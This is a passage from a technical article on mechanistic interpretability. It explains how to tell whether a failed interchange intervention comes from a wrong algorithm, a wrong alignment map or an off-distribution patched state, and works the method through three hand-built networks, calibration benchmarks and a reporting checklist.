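Gur-Arieh and colleagues let several mechanisms contribute to every answer. Pîslar and colleagues instead divide the inputs into groups and use a different algorithm for each. In their example, a model adds x and y first if x is at most 3, y and z first if x is between 4 and 6, and all three numbers at once if x is larger. For any given input, the variables of the unused algorithms have no value.

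The last of these algorithms is what they call the trivial model. Its only intermediate variable is the final answer, so it makes no claim about how the network reaches that answer. Using it for every input would give a perfect IIA and explain nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure a hypothesis's strength, the share of inputs that it assigns to a non-trivial algorithm:

$$\text{strength} = 1-\frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

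A researcher chooses the lowest acceptable interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For each algorithm, the procedure searches for a large group of inputs such that interchange interventions between them meet this threshold. It keeps the largest group, removes those inputs, and repeats the search on the rest. It assigns inputs that fit no algorithm to the trivial model.

Raising the threshold makes the hypothesis more faithful but leaves more inputs unexplained. Pîslar and colleagues measured this trade-off on a GPT-2 small model they had trained to evaluate 64 logical expressions. At a threshold of 0.8, every algorithm they tried covered all the inputs. At a threshold of 1, each single algorithm covered at most half of them, while some combinations of algorithms covered 75% and one covered 88%.

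Part of this gain comes from the procedure itself. It starts with the largest group that any single algorithm can explain and then adds others, so a combination can hardly do worse than the best algorithm in it.

A patch that does nothing could also reach some of these numbers. In the combinations that Pîslar and colleagues report, each variable has two values, and each value occurs in half of the 64 inputs. Inputs with the same value all pass with one another even if the patch does nothing, so one variable could cover 50% of the inputs and a second could cover half of the remainder, for 75% in total. The 75% results are therefore not evidence that the network switches algorithms, though the 88% result is.

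The addition task is a better test because its variables have more values. The most common sum of two numbers from 1 to 10 is 11, which occurs in 10% of inputs, so at a threshold of 1, a useless map could cover only 10% of inputs with that variable. On this task too, combinations of algorithms explained more inputs than single algorithms did at thresholds of 0.9 and above.

Swaps between groups don't count towards the IIA in this procedure. If the base is in the group that adds x and y first and the source is in the group that adds y and z first, the source has no value for x+y to copy. The hypothesis assigns an algorithm to each input but doesn't specify what the network should output after such a swap, so a researcher has to add that prediction before testing whether the network switches between algorithms.

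### When the map causes the pattern

A bad map can also produce failures that follow a pattern. Li and colleagues found this when they looked for where Llama-3.1-8B represents a city's language, using RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities and other things. They used multi-task DAS, which trains a subspace so that copying it changes one attribute but not others, such as country and time zone. Copying the subspace from Paris into a prompt about San Francisco should make the model continue "People in San Francisco speak" with "French".

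The map's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs was only 14.3%. Bucketing the cities produced one cluster of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder with a very low IIA. A classifier predicted an unseen city's bucket with 90% accuracy.

Li and colleagues blame multi-task DAS rather than concluding that Llama handles English and Spanish with a special algorithm. They think the method isolated language from the other attributes only by discarding most of the information about language. Little in the high-level model could be wrong here, since it consists only of the claims that the city determines the language and the language determines the answer.

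The 98% is even weaker evidence because, if both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer is "English" before and after the swap, so a patch that did nothing would pass. The scores within each language therefore don't show that the subspace carries language, even for those cities. The classifier's 90% shows only that the model's activations distinguish the languages.

A map can also create a pattern of failures unrelated to the variable being tested. Suppose a network always adds a and b first, but the subspace for S also carries 12% of c. Each swap then shifts the answer by 0.12 times the difference between the two values of c, and the network rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Swaps fail when the two values differ by at least 5, which is true of 30% of pairs, so IIA is 0.70.

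All swaps succeed when both inputs have c from 0 to 4 or both have c from 5 to 9. Bucketing could return exactly these two groups, and a researcher might conclude that the network treats small and large values of c differently.

Swaps across the boundary can correct that mistake. A swap between inputs with c=4 and c=5 has an error of only 0.12, so it succeeds. Such a swap would usually fail if the network changed its algorithm at c=5.

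Changing the map and the algorithm separately also helps show which one is wrong. If the old algorithm works on the failing inputs under a new map, and the new map passes its own controls, the algorithm may have been right. If the map stays the same and a new algorithm predicts the failures, the case against the old algorithm is stronger. The entity binding work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues comes closest to this. They replaced the full vector, so a badly chosen subspace can't explain why the position-based algorithm worked at the ends of the list but not in the middle.

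### Testing a repaired algorithm on new predictions

Adding enough exceptions to a high-level model can make any algorithm fit. In the extreme case, every input has its own group, so no group contains a pair to swap and no test can fail. An exception in a high-level model needn't correspond to anything in the real system, unlike a refinement in model checking.

A repaired algorithm should therefore predict results that the researcher did not use to repair it. In the network that switches at c=5, the researcher could use (5,3,6) as the base and (1,1,9) as the source. The old model predicts 2+6=8. If the site carries b+c for these inputs, the repaired model predicts 5+10=15. An output of 15 supports the repair much more than some other output that differs from 8.

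The prediction can also be about a new version of the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses an agent that sees two pairs of faces and judges whether both pairs match or both don't. If the agent does this by comparing two equalities, the same algorithm should also produce the right behaviour with shapes and arrows.

The original pairs were not enough to test the reflexive mechanism, because a patched answer of "pie" could mean either that the activations contained a pointer to "pie" or that they already contained the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the base prompt. A pointer to "cod" would fail there, but if the activations contained the answer itself, the model would still output "cod".

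The model didn't output "cod", which favoured the pointer hypothesis. A separate mechanism that suppresses words missing from the prompt could also have explained this result. But patching one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer, did make it output "cod", which rules out suppression.

Three further experiments tested other parts of the account:

| Change | Reason for the test | Result |
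|---|---|---|
| The name in the source question doesn't occur in the base prompt | The lexical mechanism has nothing to look up | The model relied on position, with many answers from nearby groups |
| Filler text makes short lists as long as a list of 20 groups | Length, not the number of groups, might weaken the position signal | The number of groups still mattered most |
| Up to 500 tokens of filler separate neighbouring groups | The account might work only on short, artificial prompts | The same mechanisms appeared, but the lexical one weakened and position became less precise |

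The filler results also show that the mechanisms carry over to longer text, but their relative strengths change. Weights fitted on short lists may therefore not predict answers in long documents.

Li and colleagues warn that most of their hypotheses had a single variable, and that large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact. Failing to find a pattern is therefore only weak evidence that the algorithm is right, especially if the algorithm is complicated.

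### Comparing algorithms that give the same answers

A repaired algorithm may have rivals that produce the same output for every input. The formula in the logic task is equivalent to

$$o_5 = (o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$$

An interchange intervention can tell the two formulas apart. Suppose only o₂ is true in the base and only o₃ is true in the source. Copying the value of "o₁ and o₂" from the source changes nothing, because it is false in both, so the answer stays false. Copying the value of "o₁ or o₃" changes it from false to true, and the answer becomes true because "o₂ or o₃" is already true in the base.

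Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 uses the first formula because DAS found "o₁ and o₂" almost perfectly. But they report searching only for that formula's variables, not for "o₁ or o₃" or "o₂ or o₃". Finding one algorithm's variables makes that algorithm more plausible, but it doesn't rule out another algorithm whose variables nobody has looked for.

This matters because both searches might succeed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a".

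They chose two algorithms for XOR and tried to match each intermediate step to a group of neurons. Both algorithms reached perfect IIA. They found 159 perfect mappings in total, even after excluding those that were only narrower versions of others.

The result held for other networks too. Méloux and colleagues trained many small networks on various logic gates and tested different algorithms on each. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates made no significant further difference.

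These maps used groups of neurons, so the problem doesn't depend on the unrestricted maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, so the 159 mappings aren't necessarily 159 different algorithms. Some of this variety is expected if a network stores a variable in several places.

It's unclear how common the problem is in language models, because exhaustive searches are possible only in very small networks. A language model has to use its activations for many tasks at once, which might leave fewer alternatives, but the number of mappings grew with the size of the networks tested. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why.

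Choosing the simplest algorithm doesn't always leave a single explanation either. It didn't in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an otherwise successful alternative.

A researcher who only needs to predict the effects of interventions can use any algorithm that predicts them reliably on new inputs, but finding out which algorithm the network uses also requires searching for the rival algorithms' variables. If two algorithms both pass, the evidence supports the claim that each fits the network, but it doesn't show which one, if either, the network uses.

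## The full procedure, worked on three small networks

The tests described so far form one procedure. The researcher changes the high-level model and the alignment map one at a time, to tell which change made the interventions succeed.

1. Write down the algorithm, the map and the inputs that the claim covers. Set some input pairs aside for later.
2. Check the code with patches whose results are known, check that the network answers the base and source inputs correctly, and measure the score of a patch that changes nothing.
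3. Run the swaps and record the output of every failed pair.
4. Test whether the patched state caused the failures. Compare the failed runs with natural runs, then rerun them with later neurons clamped to their natural ranges.
5. Search for a better map while keeping the algorithm fixed. Look first for two inputs with identical activations but different values of the variable, because one such pair ends the search at that site.
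6. Run the controls on any map that succeeds, then repeat step 4 with the new map.
7. If no map works, look for a pattern in the failures, revise the algorithm, and test it on the pairs set aside in step 1.
8. Return to step 2 with the revised algorithm. Stop when its predictions hold on new pairs or when the search budget runs out. In the second case, the cause remains unknown.

| Test | Result | What it favours | What it leaves open |
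|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with known results | An unexpected output | A bug | All three explanations |
| Ordinary runs on the base and source inputs | A wrong answer | A task error | Whether the algorithm holds where the network is right |
| Comparison with natural runs | The patched run matches a natural run with the same wrong output | A wrong map or a wrong algorithm | Which of the two |
| Clamping to the range over all natural runs | The predicted output | An off-distribution patched state | Whether a better map would avoid that state |
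| The same clamp | Still the wrong output | None of the three | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
| Search for identical activations with different values | A pair at one site | No map at that site | Other sites, unless the pair agrees on a whole layer |
| New map, same algorithm | Success on new pairs and in the controls | A wrong map | Rival algorithms, and hidden pathways under the new map |
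| The same map search on a variable known to be present | Success there, failure here | A wrong algorithm | Maps that the search could not have found |
| New algorithm, same map | Correct predictions on new pairs | A wrong algorithm | Rivals that predict the same outputs |

### Why this order, and when to go back

Steps 2 and 3 come first because they take little time and because a bug can be mistaken for any of the three explanations. Step 4 comes before the map search because it needs only a few extra runs per failure, while the search trains a new map for every site, size and restart. It also makes sense to look for hidden pathways before the search, because the experiments with planted pathways showed that DAS readily finds maps that use them.

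A good objection to this order is that the map determines which patched states the swaps produce, so a researcher can't determine whether those states are natural until the map is settled. The result of step 4 is therefore provisional, and in step 6 the researcher repeats the test for every new map.

The map search comes before any change to the algorithm because a bad map can make a correct algorithm fail on almost every pair, and a researcher might then add exceptions that the algorithm doesn't need. Li and colleagues follow the same order in their bucketing procedure but don't test the patched state separately.

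A new algorithm requires a new map search, because DAS trains on the algorithm's predictions. The informative pairs change too. With (5,3,6) as the base and (1,8,1) as the source, a+b changes from 8 to 9, so the pair can test a map for a+b, but it cannot test a map for b+c, because b+c is 9 in both inputs.

If clamping repairs only some of the failures, the researcher can set the repaired ones aside and continue with the rest. After any change to the map or the algorithm, it's best to rerun all pairs, including those that worked before.

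No experiment seems to have compared different orders. The main argument for this order is that it saves work, so someone with strong independent evidence against the algorithm could reasonably start at step 7 and run the other tests afterwards.

### Three networks with different faults

The three networks below were designed by hand so that the cause of each failure is known. Each takes three digits, a, b and c, has two hidden values, and should output a+b+c. The natural inputs are the 835 of the 1,000 possible inputs that satisfy c ≤ a+b. All three networks answer every natural input correctly.

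The high-level model again computes S = a+b and then adds c. The map assigns S to the first hidden value. With (5,3,6) as the base and (1,1,0) as the source, the predicted output is 2+6=8.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden values | a, b+c | a+b+c, a+b−c | a+b, c |
| Output | their sum | the first value | their sum plus 10·ReLU(second − first) |
| Base state | (5, 9) | (14, 2) | (8, 6) |
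| Source state | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Patched state | (1, 9) | (2, 2) | (2, 6) |
| Patched output | 10 | 2 | 48 |

All three interventions fail. To see when they would succeed, write the source input as (a′,b′,c′) and set each patched output equal to the prediction:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Network 1:}\quad & a'+b+c = a'+b'+c &&\iff b=b'\\
\text{Network 2:}\quad & a'+b'+c' = a'+b'+c &&\iff c=c'\\
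\text{Network 3:}\quad & a'+b'+c+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a'-b') = a'+b'+c &&\iff c\le a'+b'
\end{aligned}$$

The source (2,5,1) meets only the third condition. The prediction is now 7+6=13, and Networks 1, 2 and 3 output 11, 8 and 13. Only Network 3 matches the prediction, so this second source already separates it from the others.

Over all 697,225 ordered pairs of natural inputs, IIA is 10.3% for Networks 1 and 2 and 92.1% for Network 3. A patch that changes nothing scores 7.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that a score at chance usually means the map is uninformative, and that a near-perfect score may mean the hypothesis is already adequate. If we followed that rule here, we would give Networks 1 and 2 the same diagnosis, although a better map can help only one of them, and we might accept the hypothesis for Network 3.

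The pattern of failures is more useful than the score. Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed would sort them by b in Network 1 and by c in Network 2. In Network 3, the error is 10 times the amount by which c exceeds the source's a+b.

### Network 1: no map can work

The patched state (1,9) also occurs in an ordinary run on (1,4,5), a natural input whose correct answer is 10. The network is therefore computing as usual, which rules out the off-distribution explanation.

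We next check whether the map is at fault. The inputs (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) are both natural and produce the same hidden values, (1,1), but a+b is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. No function of the hidden values can give both answers, so no map, however flexible, can find a+b there. The theorem that guarantees a perfect map for any algorithm doesn't apply, because it assumes that different inputs always produce different activations.

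This network has no other hidden layer where it could store a+b, so the algorithm is wrong. A researcher could still get 8 by copying the inputs a and b themselves, but that would work in any network that adds 1, 1 and 6 correctly.

The repaired algorithm computes b+c first and then adds a. With b+c aligned to the second hidden value, copying that value from (1,1,0) into (5,3,6) should give 5+1=6, and it does. The algorithm predicts the output of every such swap.

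### Network 2: a successful patch in an unnatural state

In Network 2, the patched state (2,2) is the source's own state, so it is also natural. The failed patch copied c along with a+b, because the first hidden value is a+b+c.

This time a better map exists. The two hidden values add up to 2(a+b), so a+b varies along the direction (1,1). The difference between the source and base states is (−12,0), and its component along that direction is (−6,−6). Adding this to the base state gives

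$$(14,2)+(-6,-6)=(8,-4)$$

and the network outputs 8. With (2,5,1) as the source, the patched state is (13,1) and the output is 13. The new map succeeds on every pair.

In step 6, the researcher now checks the patched state again. The old map failed in a natural state. The new map succeeds, but in a state that no natural input produces, because a+b−c is never negative on natural inputs. The researcher would have missed this if they had tested only the old map for off-distribution states.

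The unnatural value is harmless because the output depends only on the first hidden value. Changing −4 to 0 gives (8,0), the state that the natural input (2,2,4) produces, and the output is still 8.

The map also passes the comparison with a full-vector patch. The natural source (6,1,6) has the same c as the base, so copying both hidden values should change only a+b. The full-vector patch gives the same hidden state as the subspace patch, (13,1), and both outputs are 13.

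The success doesn't rule out a rival algorithm. Network 2 never adds c to a+b in a separate step, because its first hidden value is already the total. A high-level model that adds all three numbers at once also passes every swap if the researcher aligns the total with that value. The refitted map shows that one can change a+b in the hidden layer without changing c, but not that the network calculates a+b first.

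### Network 3: a fault that natural inputs never reveal

The patched state (2,6) has a+b=2 and c=6, a combination that no natural input produces. The network's ReLU unit outputs 0 on every natural input, but in this state it outputs 4, which adds 40 to the answer. Holding the unit at 0 in the patched run gives the predicted 8.

The controls support this result. The same clamp changes none of the natural runs, including the base run, which still gives 14, so the clamp doesn't produce the predicted answer by itself.

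Projection also gives 8, but only because two errors cancel. The closest point to (2,6) with c ≤ a+b is (4,4), and moving there raises a+b by 2 and lowers c by 2. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the projection had preserved both variables, so the values are worth checking after a projection whenever a map makes this possible.

Because this network is so small, it can be tested even more simply by running it on the input (1,1,6), which isn't natural but produces exactly the patched state (2,6). Network 3 outputs 48, while Networks 1 and 2 both give the correct output. In a trained transformer, there would almost never be an input that reproduces the whole patched state.

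Clamping also works unusually well here because the faulty unit is silent in every natural run. Grant and colleagues describe a case where it would miss the problem. Their network outputs

$$y=h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4$$

and h₁ always equals h₂ in natural runs, so the two cancel. The natural state (1,1,1,1) gives 1, and the natural state (3,3,−1,−1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second into the first gives (1,3,1,1), which changes the output to −1. Each value is within its natural range, so clamping them one by one changes nothing. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

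### Why distance can't separate Networks 2 and 3

With the better map for Network 2, the same 7.9% of pairs produce unnatural states in Networks 2 and 3, those where c exceeds the source's a+b. These states all cause failures in Network 3 but none in Network 2.

No measure of distance at the hidden layer could have predicted this. Writing S for a+b, Network 3 stores (S,c) and Network 2 stores (S+c,S−c). The second pair is a rotated and reflected copy of the first, stretched by √2. Each patched state is therefore equally far from the natural states in both networks, apart from that factor, and the difference comes from what the networks compute after the hidden layer.

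Liu and Chen measured the same problem in a small synthetic network with ten classes. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the interventions that relied on planted pathways. At those thresholds, three measures of distance at the site also flagged 93–100% of harmless cases. Grant and colleagues' harmlessness test flagged 4%, and Liu and Chen's clamping test flagged none.

### Is Network 3's algorithm wrong?

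On natural inputs, Network 3 behaves exactly as the high-level model describes. A second model fits those inputs equally well:

$$\text{output}=S+c+10\max(0,c-S)$$

The two models differ only when c is greater than S, which never happens in a natural run. The swap was therefore the first test of the original algorithm on such a combination, and the algorithm failed. The second model correctly predicts 48, as well as the output of every other swap.

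The original algorithm still correctly describes every natural run, in which the network adds a and b and then adds c. But when c is 6, setting the first hidden value to 2 does not make the network continue as if a+b were 2 and add c, so the algorithm is wrong if it is also meant to describe what happens under this intervention.

Liu and Chen also treat harm as relative to the claim, but they were mainly concerned with successful interventions. A success that depends on unusual activity may still show that a subspace is sufficient to control the output, but it is poor evidence about the natural mechanism. The failure in Network 3, by contrast, refutes a claim about control without refuting the claim about the natural mechanism.

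Dropping the pairs where c exceeds the source's a+b would raise IIA from 92.1% to 100%. This is legitimate if the claim covers only natural combinations, because the rule is based on the inputs, not on which swaps failed. But the report should include both scores.

A more flexible map could hide the problem altogether. Instead of (2,6), it could install (4.5,3.5), a state that no natural input produces. These values also add up to 8 and don't activate the ReLU unit, so IIA would be perfect even though the map itself had computed the answer.

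### Calibrating the procedure on known networks

The constructed networks show that the tests can find each fault, but not how often the tests would be right in practice. Measuring that requires many networks where someone knows the algorithm, the map and the cause of each failure.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to obtain a network with a known algorithm. One is to compile a program into the network's weights, and the other is to use training to force the network to follow the program.

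*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into a transformer. The compiled networks are good for checking code and catching obvious errors in a method, but they don't closely resemble trained networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the compiled networks' weights and activations are zero and that none of their features overlap. A map search that works on them may therefore fail on an ordinary network.

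The training method, interchange intervention training, comes from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). During training, it makes the same swaps in the network and in a chosen high-level model and penalises the network when the two outputs differ.

Gupta and colleagues found that this training doesn't guarantee that a network uses the intended algorithm. The networks they trained this way reached an IIA of 100%, but parts outside the map still affected the output. Their stricter version also swaps activations in those parts and penalises any change in the answer.

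They used it to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Eighty-five follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified account of how GPT-2 small completes the "Mary and John" sentences. The networks' weights resemble those of ordinarily trained networks much more than compiled weights do.

InterpBench has several limits as a test of this procedure:

- Its known maps assign variables to whole attention heads, MLPs or layers. It therefore can't score the subspaces that DAS learns, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work.
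- Its guarantee covers only inputs from the task. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, parts outside the known algorithm did affect the output.
- Its networks have very small gradients, possibly because of the strict training. DAS relies on gradients, so a failed search on these networks may not show how the search performs elsewhere.

Interchange intervention training also tends to remove the fault that Network 3 has. Training Network 3 this way on all pairs of natural inputs would have penalized it for outputting 48 instead of 8 on swaps that produce (2,6). Networks trained this way are therefore likely to have too few failures from off-distribution states for a calibration study. The study would have to add such failures, for example by planting hidden pathways after training.

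Such a study could create all three kinds of failure like this:

| Cause | How to create the failure | How to confirm the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | Test a rival algorithm on a network that follows a known one | Show that no map of the permitted kind fits the rival |
| Wrong map | Keep the known algorithm and align its variable with another site or direction | Show that the known map succeeds on the same pairs |
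| Off-distribution patched state | Keep the known algorithm and map, and plant a pathway that is silent in natural runs | Switch the pathway off and obtain the predicted output |

The check on the wrong algorithm matters because a network can fit more than one algorithm, as Network 2 does. Whoever diagnoses the failures shouldn't know which fault each network has. Some networks should have two faults, and "unresolved" should be an allowed answer. The results could then show how often the procedure leads to the wrong cause and how often it ends in "unresolved".

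### The closest existing study

No published study appears to have scored a three-way diagnosis of this kind. In the closest study, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems with known explanations, including a gas, a computer processor and a transformer compiled with Tracr. They then made invalid versions by changing the model, the map or the conditions under which the explanation holds.

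These changes correspond closely to the three explanations for a failed intervention. Méloux and colleagues tested whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones, but they didn't test which part of an invalid explanation was at fault. Their benchmark could be a good starting point for that test, since they know what they changed in each case.

IIA detected only two of six subtle faults designed to test detection. Causal abstraction error, a metric proposed by the researchers who designed the faults, detected all six. It sets high-level variables to values from their whole range, puts the low-level system into corresponding states and compares the results. It also disturbs parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation, which IIA does not change.

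In one of the six experiments, these tests interfered with each other. The experiment compared a valid explanation with an invalid one that was wrong only about intermediate states the system never reaches in normal operation. Disturbing the supposedly irrelevant parts sometimes pushed the system into the same region, even when the explanation was valid. This raised the valid explanation's error and made the two explanations harder to tell apart. A test for missing parts of an algorithm can create the off-distribution problem that another test is meant to detect.

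Méloux and colleagues also measured how many interventions it takes to detect a rare error. They compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence, then tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. Longer sequences made this error rarer, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to sequence length. In general, the number of interventions needed to detect an error that affects a fraction p of inputs is proportional to 1/p, whatever the size of the network.

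Network 3 fails on 7.9% of pairs, so a test of 20 random pairs would miss the fault about 19% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 37 pairs.

Two other papers from 2026 show why controls are still needed when the answer is known. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses InterpBench and four published analyses of language models. It tests their reference explanations alongside new candidates, rather than assuming the references do better.

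*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether transformers trained on synthetic data represent the hidden states that generated it. On the easiest version of the task, an untrained network showed transitions between states similar to the trained network's, so finding them was not evidence of learning. The trained network had a clear advantage on the medium version, but the state-based description failed on the hard version. A calibration study that used only easy tasks could therefore make the procedure look better than it is.

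### What to report after a failed intervention

A report of a failed intervention should let someone else test an explanation that the original researcher didn't consider. The most useful thing to include for this is a file that lists every pair with its predicted and actual outputs.

For Network 3, a short report could contain the following:

| Item | Entry for Network 3 |
|---|---|
| Claim and the inputs it covers | The network adds a and b, then c, for digits with c ≤ a+b |
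| Map and how the researcher chose it | a+b is the first hidden value; fixed before the test |
| Accuracy without intervention | 100% on 835 natural inputs |
| Pairs tested | All 697,225 ordered pairs |
| IIA and floor | 92.1%, against 7.7% for a patch that changes nothing |
| Failures | 55,275 pairs, each too high by 10 times the amount by which c exceeds the source's a+b |
| Patched states | Every failed pair has a combination of a+b and c that no natural input has |
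| Tests of the patched state | Holding the ReLU unit at 0 gives the predicted output on every failed pair and changes no natural run |
| Other maps and algorithms tried | No other map; one revised algorithm, which predicts every swap |
| Conclusion | The original algorithm describes natural runs but not all edited ones |

For a trained network, the report should also give the number of sites, subspace sizes, restarts and random seeds in each map search, including failed searches. If clamping was used, it should state which natural runs the ranges came from and how often the clamp changed successful interventions.

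Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that could affect later layers and repeating the intervention in different contexts. The repetition matters for Network 3, where the researcher would have seen no failure if (2,5,1) had been the only source.
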